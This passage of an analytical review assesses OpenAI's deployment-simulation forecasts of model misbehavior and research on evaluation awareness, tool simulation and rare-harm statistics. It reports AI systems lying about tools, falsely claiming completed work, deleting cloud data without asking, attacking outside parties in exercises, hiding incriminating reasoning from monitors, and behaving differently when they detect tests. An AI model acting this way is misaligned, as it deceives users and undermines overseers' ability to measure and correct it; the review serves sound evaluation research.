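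The other comparison was with the previous-rate baseline, which forecasts that each behavior will be as common as it was with the last model. This forecast requires no testing of the new model and cannot predict a change, but it is hard to beat when successive models are alike. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of nine of the 20 behaviors changed by a factor of less than 1.5.

### Predicting the direction of change

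Challenging Prompts covers nine categories, so there were 27 changes to predict across three new releases. The table shows how many each method predicted correctly, with 95% Wilson intervals calculated for this reference.

| Change in live rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× or more | 12 of 13 (67–99%) | 7 of 13 (29–77%) |
| Less than 1.5× | 8 of 14 (33–79%) | 9 of 14 (39–84%) |
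| All changes | 20 of 27 (55–87%) | 16 of 27 (41–75%) |

The intervals are too narrow because they treat the 27 changes as independent. Hate, extremism and sexual content involving minors all became more common with GPT-5.1, less common with GPT-5.2, and more common again with GPT-5.4. A method that got the change in one category right was likely to get the others right too.

Deployment simulation's advantage comes entirely from the large changes. Neither method did much better than chance on the small ones, which is unsurprising because a small change can be a rise from 11.4 to 13.7 per 100,000.

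Even among the large changes, the two methods gave different results in only five cases. The simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would win all five about one time in 16. Three of the five cases were about extremism, where every model had passed every prompt in Challenging Prompts, so the score could not change. Williams and colleagues count these ties as wrong, which is fair for a developer who wanted a warning. But the ties mean that the test had become too easy, not that it predicted a change in the wrong direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

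The simulation was nearly as accurate on a wider set of behaviors. It predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes when Williams and colleagues included the categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover.

### Scoring the predicted rates

A developer also needs to know how common a misbehavior will be. Before seeing GPT-5.4's live rates, the team registered a rule for scoring such forecasts. If the forecast rate is *p*, and the grader flags *K* of *N* live replies, the score is

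−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

Lower scores are better. Each flagged reply adds −ln *p*, which is large if the forecast rate was very low. Each unflagged reply adds −ln(1 − *p*), which is tiny for any low forecast, but there are far more of these replies. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the rate they believe.

The rule gives much more weight to common behaviors than to rare ones. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5 and the one for fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5. But the added penalty relative to a perfect forecast was about 40 times as large for fabricated facts as for extremism, because fabricated facts were 70 times as common. This weighting makes sense if every flagged reply is equally bad. Someone who considers extremist propaganda worse than an invented fact might prefer to score forecasts by the factor they are off by, as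 Williams and colleagues do in most of the paper.

To compare two forecasts, the researchers subtracted one forecast's score from the other's for each behavior and averaged the differences. If the forecasts were equally good, each difference would have been just as likely to have the opposite sign, so they recalculated the average for every possible combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the average favored the simulation at least as much as the actual average did. There are 512 combinations with nine behaviors and about a million with 20.

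They did this three times, with different results:

| Version of the forecasts | p against the previous-rate baseline | p against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | .64 | .13 |
| April 20, after changes to the simulation | .20 | .006 |
| After corrections | .66 | .047 |

After GPT-5.4's release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit. For harassment, the revised forecast was less accurate than the estimate OpenAI published at release. The revised forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 and the published estimate works out to 46.6, while the live rate was 63.4.

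Williams and colleagues found two mistakes after seeing the results. A programming error had made the Challenging Prompts estimates less accurate, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look much worse. Both mistakes favored the simulation, and the team corrected them. They say the final result does not support the claim that the simulation beats the previous-rate baseline, and that the .047 result against Challenging Prompts should not be considered confirmatory.

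OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 predictions only as "pre-registered", which a reader would reasonably take to mean that OpenAI made them before release. The forecasts that OpenAI did make before release had no statistically significant advantage over either rival.

Despite the p-value of .66, the simulation may still be better than assuming no change, because the result depended on a few behaviors. The simulation did very well on lying about tools, where it forecast 198.2 per 100,000 and the live rate rose from 65.0 to 206.8. It did badly on fabricated facts, forecasting a drop to 127.2 when the rate rose from 267.7 to 322.3. If fabricated facts were left out, the average would favor the simulation.

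The results for that category may be unreliable. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from conversations makes the grader report fabrications that aren't there, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also says the grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise. But dropping a category after it has hurt the result would defeat the purpose of registering the test in advance.

The advantage over Challenging Prompts is similarly concentrated, with about 97% of it coming from three of the nine categories. In one of these, nonviolent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had passed every difficult prompt, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000. The live rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The simulation's forecast was accurate, but its advantage here is partly due to the fact that fitting a line to the logarithm of a failure rate works poorly when there are no failures.

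### What the correlation of .91 contains

The correlation of .91 across the 60 forecasts pools common and rare behaviors, so much of it could come from knowing which are which. The published rates for GPT-5.4's nine content categories make it possible to check. All figures are per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, simulated | GPT-5.4, simulated (the forecast) | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, live |
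|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 100.3 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 37.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 14.3 | 25.1 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 26.2 | 15.9 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 9.5 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 19.7 | 12.0 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

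Williams and colleagues don't report the correlations below, which we calculated from their rates. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-5.4's live rates correlate .92 with the forecast, close to the headline figure. But they also correlate .88 with GPT-5.2's live rates, which OpenAI already had. The forecast correlates .98 with those older rates. Both the forecast and the older rates put sexual content and harassment at the top and extremism at the bottom, and anyone who knew that could have achieved a high correlation without running a simulation.

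The small gap between .88 and .92 is a poor measure of the simulation's incremental validity, because rates differ far more between behaviors than between models. Comparing how each behavior's rate changes from one model to the next avoids this problem. For hate, the simulated rate rose by a factor of 1.8 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the live rate by a factor of 2.2. For violent wrongdoing, both rates fell by a factor of about 1.6.

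Across the nine categories, the logarithms of the predicted and actual changes correlate .83, with a 95% interval from .37 to .96. The previous-rate baseline predicts no change in any category, so it can't account for this correlation. Without extremism, the category that changed most, the correlation is .86. Although .83 is lower than .91, it is better evidence that the simulation works, because knowing that harassment is more common than extremism isn't enough to produce it.

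The evidence is weaker for the full set of 20 behaviors. The forecasts correlate .88 with GPT-5.4's live rates, barely higher than the .87 correlation between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's live rates. The paper doesn't list simulated GPT-5.2 rates for all 20 behaviors, so the predicted change has to be calculated as the difference between the forecast and GPT-5.2's live rate. Predicted and actual changes then correlate .39, with an interval from −.06 to .71. The same calculation for the nine content categories gives .78. Most of the drop is due to one behavior, calculator hacking, and the correlation for the other 19 is .73.

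OpenAI also emphasizes that the forecasts had a median multiplicative error of 1.5, meaning that half of them were within a factor of 1.5 of the live rate. That would be accurate enough for many purposes, but for GPT-5.4 the previous-rate baseline also had a median error of about 1.5.

Williams and colleagues point out that their method did better on the larger changes, which matter more. It was closer than the baseline for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This contrast is partly a result of the grouping, because the baseline is off by at least a factor of 1.5 on every behavior in the first group and by less on every behavior in the second. Still, missing a large increase is usually worse for a developer than wrongly expecting a small one.

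### Calculator hacking

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the grader found 35.2 in live traffic, 21 times as many. The forecast implied a drop of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

Calculator hacking is also the best example of the method finding a new misbehavior. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and no earlier test had covered it. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations from GPT-5, their automated audit detected it, so the older model's conversations were enough to elicit the new misbehavior.

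The team rightly calls this evidence limited. They already knew calculator hacking was present, and it was the most common misaligned behavior in GPT-5.1. The audit has not been tested on a rarer behavior, because the study found no new kind of misbehavior above its detection threshold in GPT-5.4's live traffic.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a simulation of its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had produced no calculator hacking. Given the forecast for GPT-5.4, that result is only weakly reassuring. OpenAI has changed the simulation since that forecast, but to settle the matter it would need to check that the new version reproduces calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

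### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated setting differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own live traffic as well as on GPT-5.2's. The total error is then a product:

forecast / live rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / live rate)

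The first factor measures how much the conversations changed, and the second measures how artificial the setting is. The two can cancel out, so a forecast can be exactly right by luck. This would happen if the old conversations halved the rate and the artificial setting doubled it.

The researchers had expected the change in conversations to matter more, but the artificial setting caused most of the largest errors. In a perfectly realistic setting, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search run today may not return what it returned last month.

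This is good news for the method, since a company can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the calculation requires live traffic from the new model, so nobody can do it before release. A developer can, however, simulate the old model in advance and compare the result with that model's known live rates. The simulation gave two-thirds of the true harassment rate for GPT-5.2, so its estimate for GPT-5.4 is probably too low as well.

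That suggests correcting the forecast by multiplying the old model's live rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For harassment, this gives 56.0 × (36.5 / 37.6), or about 54, which is much closer to the live rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. Across the nine content categories, by this reference's calculation, the correction reduces the median error from a factor of 1.5 to 1.25, compared with 1.35 for the previous-rate baseline. Nine categories from one release can't establish that the correction works in general, and nobody registered it in advance. However, OpenAI now reports its forecasts similarly, by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one.

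Misbehavior rates also drift within a single release, typically by more than they change at the next one. However, the behaviors that varied most tended to change more when a new model was released.

Drift in how people use ChatGPT limits how accurate any forecast can be. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on January 31, and the GPT-5.4 traffic used to test the forecasts ran from March 12 to March 26, so part of the error could come from changes in usage during the six weeks between them. Williams and colleagues chose a long historical window to get a broad sample, but now think the most recent conversations might have been better.

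### The releases since

The forecasting method has been checked too few times to earn much trust. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 but called the method "still experimental". By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it thought comparing those forecasts with GPT-5.5's live traffic would no longer be fair. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future.

Changes in measurement also make it hard to track a rate over time. OpenAI forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy, compared with 8.6 of every 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it predicted about the same overall amount of disallowed content from both models, so the new measurement probably explains much of the drop.

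Most of the changes OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 are modest. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and false claims of completed work to fall by about 30%. It called a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing many behaviors at once. By that standard, testing 20 behaviors would yield about two significant changes even if nothing had changed. The forecasts are therefore more useful as predictions to check later than as findings about the model.

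OpenAI has also applied the method to its own employees' coding work, using another model to imitate the tools. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI reports that monitoring of actual internal use showed increases of similar size. This is encouraging, but OpenAI does not give numbers that others can compare.

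For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated two models on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

The monitor relies on what a model writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to misbehavior that the monitor missed. OpenAI says its other alignment tests also favor Astra, so missed misbehavior is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

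### One company's chats, graded by its own model

The study suggests that when a new model resembles the last one and people use it in about the same way, developers can often use replayed real conversations to predict which common misbehaviors will change a lot. That is more than was possible with Challenging Prompts, and far more than anyone has shown for most safety tests. Replaying real conversations also avoids an obvious weakness of tests that researchers invent, since models rarely take these conversations for tests.

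However, the sample leaves out some ChatGPT users and conversations. In addition to business accounts and outside software, the team excluded people who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data and all Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to a user's history. People probably use these two privacy options more for sensitive subjects, where some of the listed misbehaviors might be more common. A forecast could therefore be accurate for the sample but too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

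The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models in the study. Because it graded both the simulated and the live replies, a match between them shows only that the forecast predicted the grader's labels. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, and an imperfect grader can still detect a doubling in a rate. But the figure of 63.4 cases of harassment per 100,000 estimates how often GPT-5 Thinking would flag harassment, and people might flag it more or less often.

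All four releases also came from one family of models over about seven months. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do, because old conversations contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do. If a new model could manage people's bank accounts, for example, its worst failures might come from requests that no one had made to its predecessor. There is no evidence yet on whether the method works for other companies' chatbots.

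Some commentators have welcomed the new emphasis on ordinary traffic. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi argued that it matters little whether someone can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as such statements are rare in practice. This standard is sensible for hateful text, where the harm depends largely on how much of it people see, but not for help with building a weapon, where a single success could do enormous damage even if it happened in only one in ten million conversations.

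## What makes a test resemble deployment

Deployment simulation differs from a traditional test in its prompts, its tools and how easily a model can recognize it. OpenAI's forecasts alone can't show how much each difference matters. Other experiments have changed these factors one at a time, or nearly so, and a medical study has examined how people respond to the model, which replayed conversations leave out.

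### Old conversations in place of new ones

To see how much the prompts matter, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. These forecasts missed the live rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. For a live rate of 20 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 8 or 49 from WildChat and about 11 or 35 from recent traffic.

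That is a fairly small loss for prompts two or three years old. WildChat also differs from current use in other ways. Its users knew strangers would read their chats, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects, and they had little occasion to ask for the long tasks with tools that people now give models.

Sheahan and Carroll describe the same work in a blog post, with somewhat different figures. For misaligned behaviors such as lying about tools, the average error is a factor of 3.6 in the post and 2.5 in the paper. The post covers the paper's three models plus the older o3 and GPT-5, which is why some numbers differ, according to a footnote. The post also tracks 19 behaviors instead of 20, and the two lists don't match exactly, so figures from the post and the paper aren't directly comparable.

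The post has the better evidence that old chats can reveal differences between models. For each of 18 behaviors, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their live rates and again by their rates on WildChat. The average rank correlation was .57 (p = .00002). Each correlation covers a single behavior, so pooling across behaviors can't explain the result. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about its live rate, although the conversations long predate that behavior.

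Old chats worked worst for six behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll consider most connected to agents, including false claims of finished work and invented tool results. They report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. That number is hard to reconcile with the average error factor of 3.6 for misaligned behaviors. An error factor can't be less than 1, and the six make up three-quarters of the misaligned behaviors in the post, so an ordinary average would have to be at least 28. Presumably the two figures come from different calculations.

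The six behaviors also scored significantly worse under the rule used for the GPT-5.4 forecasts, but they include the four most common behaviors in GPT-5.4's traffic, which that rule weights most heavily. WildChat is probably a worse guide to agents' misbehavior, as one would expect from short chats, but the "37 times" figure shouldn't be taken literally.

Outside auditors are also at a disadvantage because AI companies rarely let them read a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their grader, the average error for misaligned behaviors rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the larger set of models, however, errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a grader often can't tell that a model is hiding doubts without seeing them in its reasoning.

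### Whether a model can tell

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it by showing complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or real use. The copy labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but 5.4% of live conversations. The rate for simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate.

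The detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the live conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

If a model could tell traditional tests from real use this well and misbehaved only when it judged a conversation to be real, it would behave well in at least 98.9% of the tests but could, in principle, misbehave in up to 95% of real conversations.

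Nobody has found a released model that does this. The researchers also asked the detector outright, which gave it an advantage over a model at work. While doing the tasks, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment evaluations and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% in live traffic. These figures may miss cases where the model recognized a test but didn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a model can distinguish tests from real use internally without mentioning it, and that neither explicit remarks nor internal measurements reliably show how much the distinction affects its output.

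How well models recognize tests also depends heavily on the materials they are shown. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts from many sources as tests or real conversations. The chance that a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation ranged from .76 to .89, compared with .5 for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families compared, the newest model did best.

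In real conversations, the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. Every judge found the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 most like real use. Rewriting up to nine of the latest messages with another model barely reduced the effect. This is a problem for anyone who replays one company's chats with another company's model, because the earlier replies may make a real conversation look artificial.

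Models that appear to recognize a test are sometimes only recognizing its format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave open models prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, so some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. The best model scored only .62 on the same scale. Llama-3.1-8B fell from .64 on ordinary transcripts to .49, no better than guessing, because it called almost anything in benchmark format a test.

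A test designer can remove such formatting, but the task itself may still look suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes the *task* from the *environment*, meaning the simulated users and tools around it. Many of the dangers the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a well-informed model has reason to suspect a test even when the environment is convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* supports this with experiments on open-weight models, in which the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario.

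Intuition isn't a very good guide to which details give a test away. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measured how features of a scenario affected whether Claude 4.5 models brought up testing on their own. The researchers expected threats to the model and conflicts between its goals and people's to have a large influence, since the scenarios discussed them at length, but each had at most a 2-to-1 effect.

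### How far the belief changes behavior

A model might recognize a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, so a high detection rate doesn't prove that test scores are wrong. To find out whether recognizing a test affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change whether it believes it is being tested and keep the task the same.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows that adding one sentence to the prompt changed the answers of all 20 models tested. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied five forecasts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the runs, the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence lowered average willingness by 13.4 points (95% interval 10.7 to 16.2), from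 20.7 to 7.3.

The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. The chance of success had the most influence in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the most influence in 12 when it was included. The shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The relative weight of civilian victims did not clearly increase overall. An evaluator therefore couldn't recover the models' usual judgments by adding 13 points to their scores.

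This 13-point difference doesn't measure the gap between tests and deployment. The prompt was clearly artificial even without the extra sentence, so some models may already have suspected a test. The sentence also reveals what the test is about, and a model could be reacting to that hint more than to being tested.

*HarvestBench* (2026) partly separates the effect of knowing that there is a test from the effect of knowing what it measures. It puts AI agents in a simulated game where sparing animals puts them at a disadvantage. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation lowered a Claude Sonnet model's rate of killing animals from 19% to 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 7.5% to 5.8%, which was not statistically significant. When the agents were told that the treatment of animals counted toward the score, both rates fell below 1%. Knowing what the test measured therefore had a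 much larger effect than knowing that there was a test. However, the last instruction also gave the agents a new goal, so part of the drop may come from simply following instructions.

The effect can be even smaller, and it doesn't have to come from a belief about testing. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If models behaved better only because they believed they were being tested, telling them the situation was real should have raised compliance. It seems more likely that both statements made the requests appear more serious.

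Most individual models changed little. Of 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant effect. With a simpler grader that looked for keywords, only one did. Calling the situation hypothetical barely changed average compliance across models, but it raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points.

A test can make a model look better or worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models that detect a test sometimes try to perform well, but sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests because no real harm seems possible. The kind of test a model suspects may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance in one open model, Qwen3-32B, to a suspicion that the user is testing its abilities rather than its safety.

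Both problems affect a recent set of tests from the AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded whether the models tried to attack an outside party unrelated to the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. But the possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and it came up much more often in the later models' reasoning. The institute can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

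OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem. It attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had believed that real people were at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues still count the attacks as violations, which is reasonable because the instructions didn't permit them even in a simulation. Nobody changed the models' beliefs in either case, so the results suggest that distortion is possible but don't measure it.

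Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to change its belief that it is being tested. In *steering*, they add or subtract a pattern of activity that they associate with recognizing a test. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that suppressing the pattern sometimes made misaligned responses more common. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* puts the change at 0% to 8%.

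A drop from a perfect score to 8% would be a serious distortion, but steering may change more than the model's belief that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the pattern for recognizing tests may overlap with one that makes a model refuse requests. Subtracting the test-recognition pattern could then weaken refusals directly, even if the model's belief had no influence on them. More misbehavior after steering is therefore consistent with a distorted test but doesn't prove that the test was distorted.

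Evaluators can also compare runs in which a model mentions testing with runs in which it doesn't. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes work by the research company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute that found such remarks inflate measured safety in newer open-weight models. But a model that never mentions a test may still react to it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in test-like settings. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning, the gap between settings was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

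Results from another specially trained model suggest that the wording of a reassurance matters. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the model produced a particular marker when it took a prompt for a test. Telling the model that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can evaluate a deployed model too. Researchers trained both sets of models to react to tests, so these models are useful for checking detection methods but don't show how often ordinary models react.

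### Imitating an agent's tools

An agent's old tasks are hard to replay because the files and services behind its tools change. Letting an unreleased model use live systems instead could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, such as deleted data or leaked secrets.

Williams and colleagues tested whether a second model could convincingly simulate a coding agent's tools. They took tasks from a collection of about 120,000 that OpenAI employees had given the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the last stage of each task while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw the real and simulated endings in random order and had to pick the real one.

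With no extra information, the simulation fooled the judge only 11.6% of the time. With four aids, this rose to 49.5%, about what one would expect if the judge were guessing:

- The simulator could read the original session and reuse its tool responses. This also let it reproduce chance failures, such as a lost connection, which often lead models to misbehave.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and could run commands on it.
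- It could search a database of past tool calls and their responses.
- It could look things up on network services without being able to change anything.

Each aid the team tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits added up. Much of the realism therefore came from good records, which OpenAI has for its own employees' work but an outside auditor usually would not have.

The 49.5% measures how well the simulation fools one judge. The team adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and the same model served as both, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes. Convincing transcripts may also contain too much or too little misbehavior. In a separate test, though, GPT-5.4 redid its own past tasks with simulated tools and misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones.

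Newer models may be better at recognizing simulations. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, which used a different simulator, the share of runs in which a model stated that its tool results were fabricated was 89% for Astra, 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and less than 10% for most of the other models. Cybersecurity exercises often do have simulated parts, so models may suspect simulation more readily there than in everyday coding. Still, the model that a developer wants to test next year could detect a simulation that GPT-5.4 judged to be real.

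### Real people and simulated ones

The outcome of medical advice depends on what the patient says and then does, so even a perfectly realistic test question may not predict it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study of 1,298 participants from the UK. Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to choose what care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

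The study measures whether advice is useful and safe, not whether a model deceives people or pursues goals of its own. It is relevant here because the researchers compared three ways of testing the same models with how real people fared:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
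| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right care about as often as people who used a model, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. A developer who had tested only the models would have expected them to help users a lot.

Exam questions were no better at predicting how users would do. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

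Simulated patients are cheaper than human participants and can hold a conversation, but in the study they were too consistent. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted each of the models. For each combination of model and scenario, there were ten simulated patients. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right care or none did. Real people with the same model and scenario varied much more.

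Bean and colleagues also checked whether scenarios that went badly in simulation went badly with people too. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, people using GPT-4o chose the right care only 3.3 points more often. The difference was 3.1 points for Llama 3 and 2.0 for Command R+, and only GPT-4o's was clearly above zero. They found no relation for naming conditions. Each estimate rests on only ten scenarios, so the study could have missed a modest relation. The estimates also compare medical scenarios rather than models, so they can't show whether testing with simulated patients would identify the better of two models.

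The three models date from 2024, and today's models may ask better questions or explain themselves more clearly. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone actually in pain might describe them more fully or less clearly. Even so, the tests failed to predict the results for the models and people in the study.

Much of the trouble began with incomplete first messages, which left out information the model needed in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Replaying real conversations would preserve the incomplete messages, which is an advantage over using an invented patient given the full case.

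But replay ends with the model's reply, and much of the drop in accuracy came afterward, when people chose their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, about twice as often as people named one in their final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at choosing among them. A grader that checked only whether the reply included a correct suggestion would have counted many of these conversations as successes.

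## Estimating harms too rare to appear in a test

If a developer runs 100,000 test conversations and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at a 95% confidence level. Over a billion conversations, that rate would produce about 30,000 failures. Developers therefore need other ways to estimate the rarest harms, and most of these either make the failure artificially common or extrapolate from near misses.

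### What zero failures means

If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = .05, so *p* = 1 − .05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A single failure increases the number of runs needed to establish a given bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI controllers in simulated environments, calculates that 45 runs without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With one failure, 77 runs are needed, and with two, 105.

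The bound is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate may be zero. How reassuring a clean result is depends on how common the harm was likely to be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a feared harm rate with a rate half as high. If the feared rate is 1 in 100, 520 clean prompts cut the odds favoring it over the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the feared rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result multiplies those odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence against it. Even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds when the feared rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

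This all assumes that the test uses the same kinds of prompts as real use. A hundred thousand chats about homework with no failures give no bound on the failure rate of an agent that edits databases. It also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles from 3 to 6 in 100,000.

The trials must be independent too. If a developer tries 1,000 prompts 100 times each, and the prompt alone decides whether the model fails, there are only 1,000 independent trials and the bound is 3 in 1,000. Published reports of zero failures often don't make clear whether the trials were independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks that the model could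 try 30 times each. Neither count can simply be used as *n* in the formula. A reported "0%" with no denominator could also be a small failure rate rounded down.

### Ruling out a new kind of misbehavior

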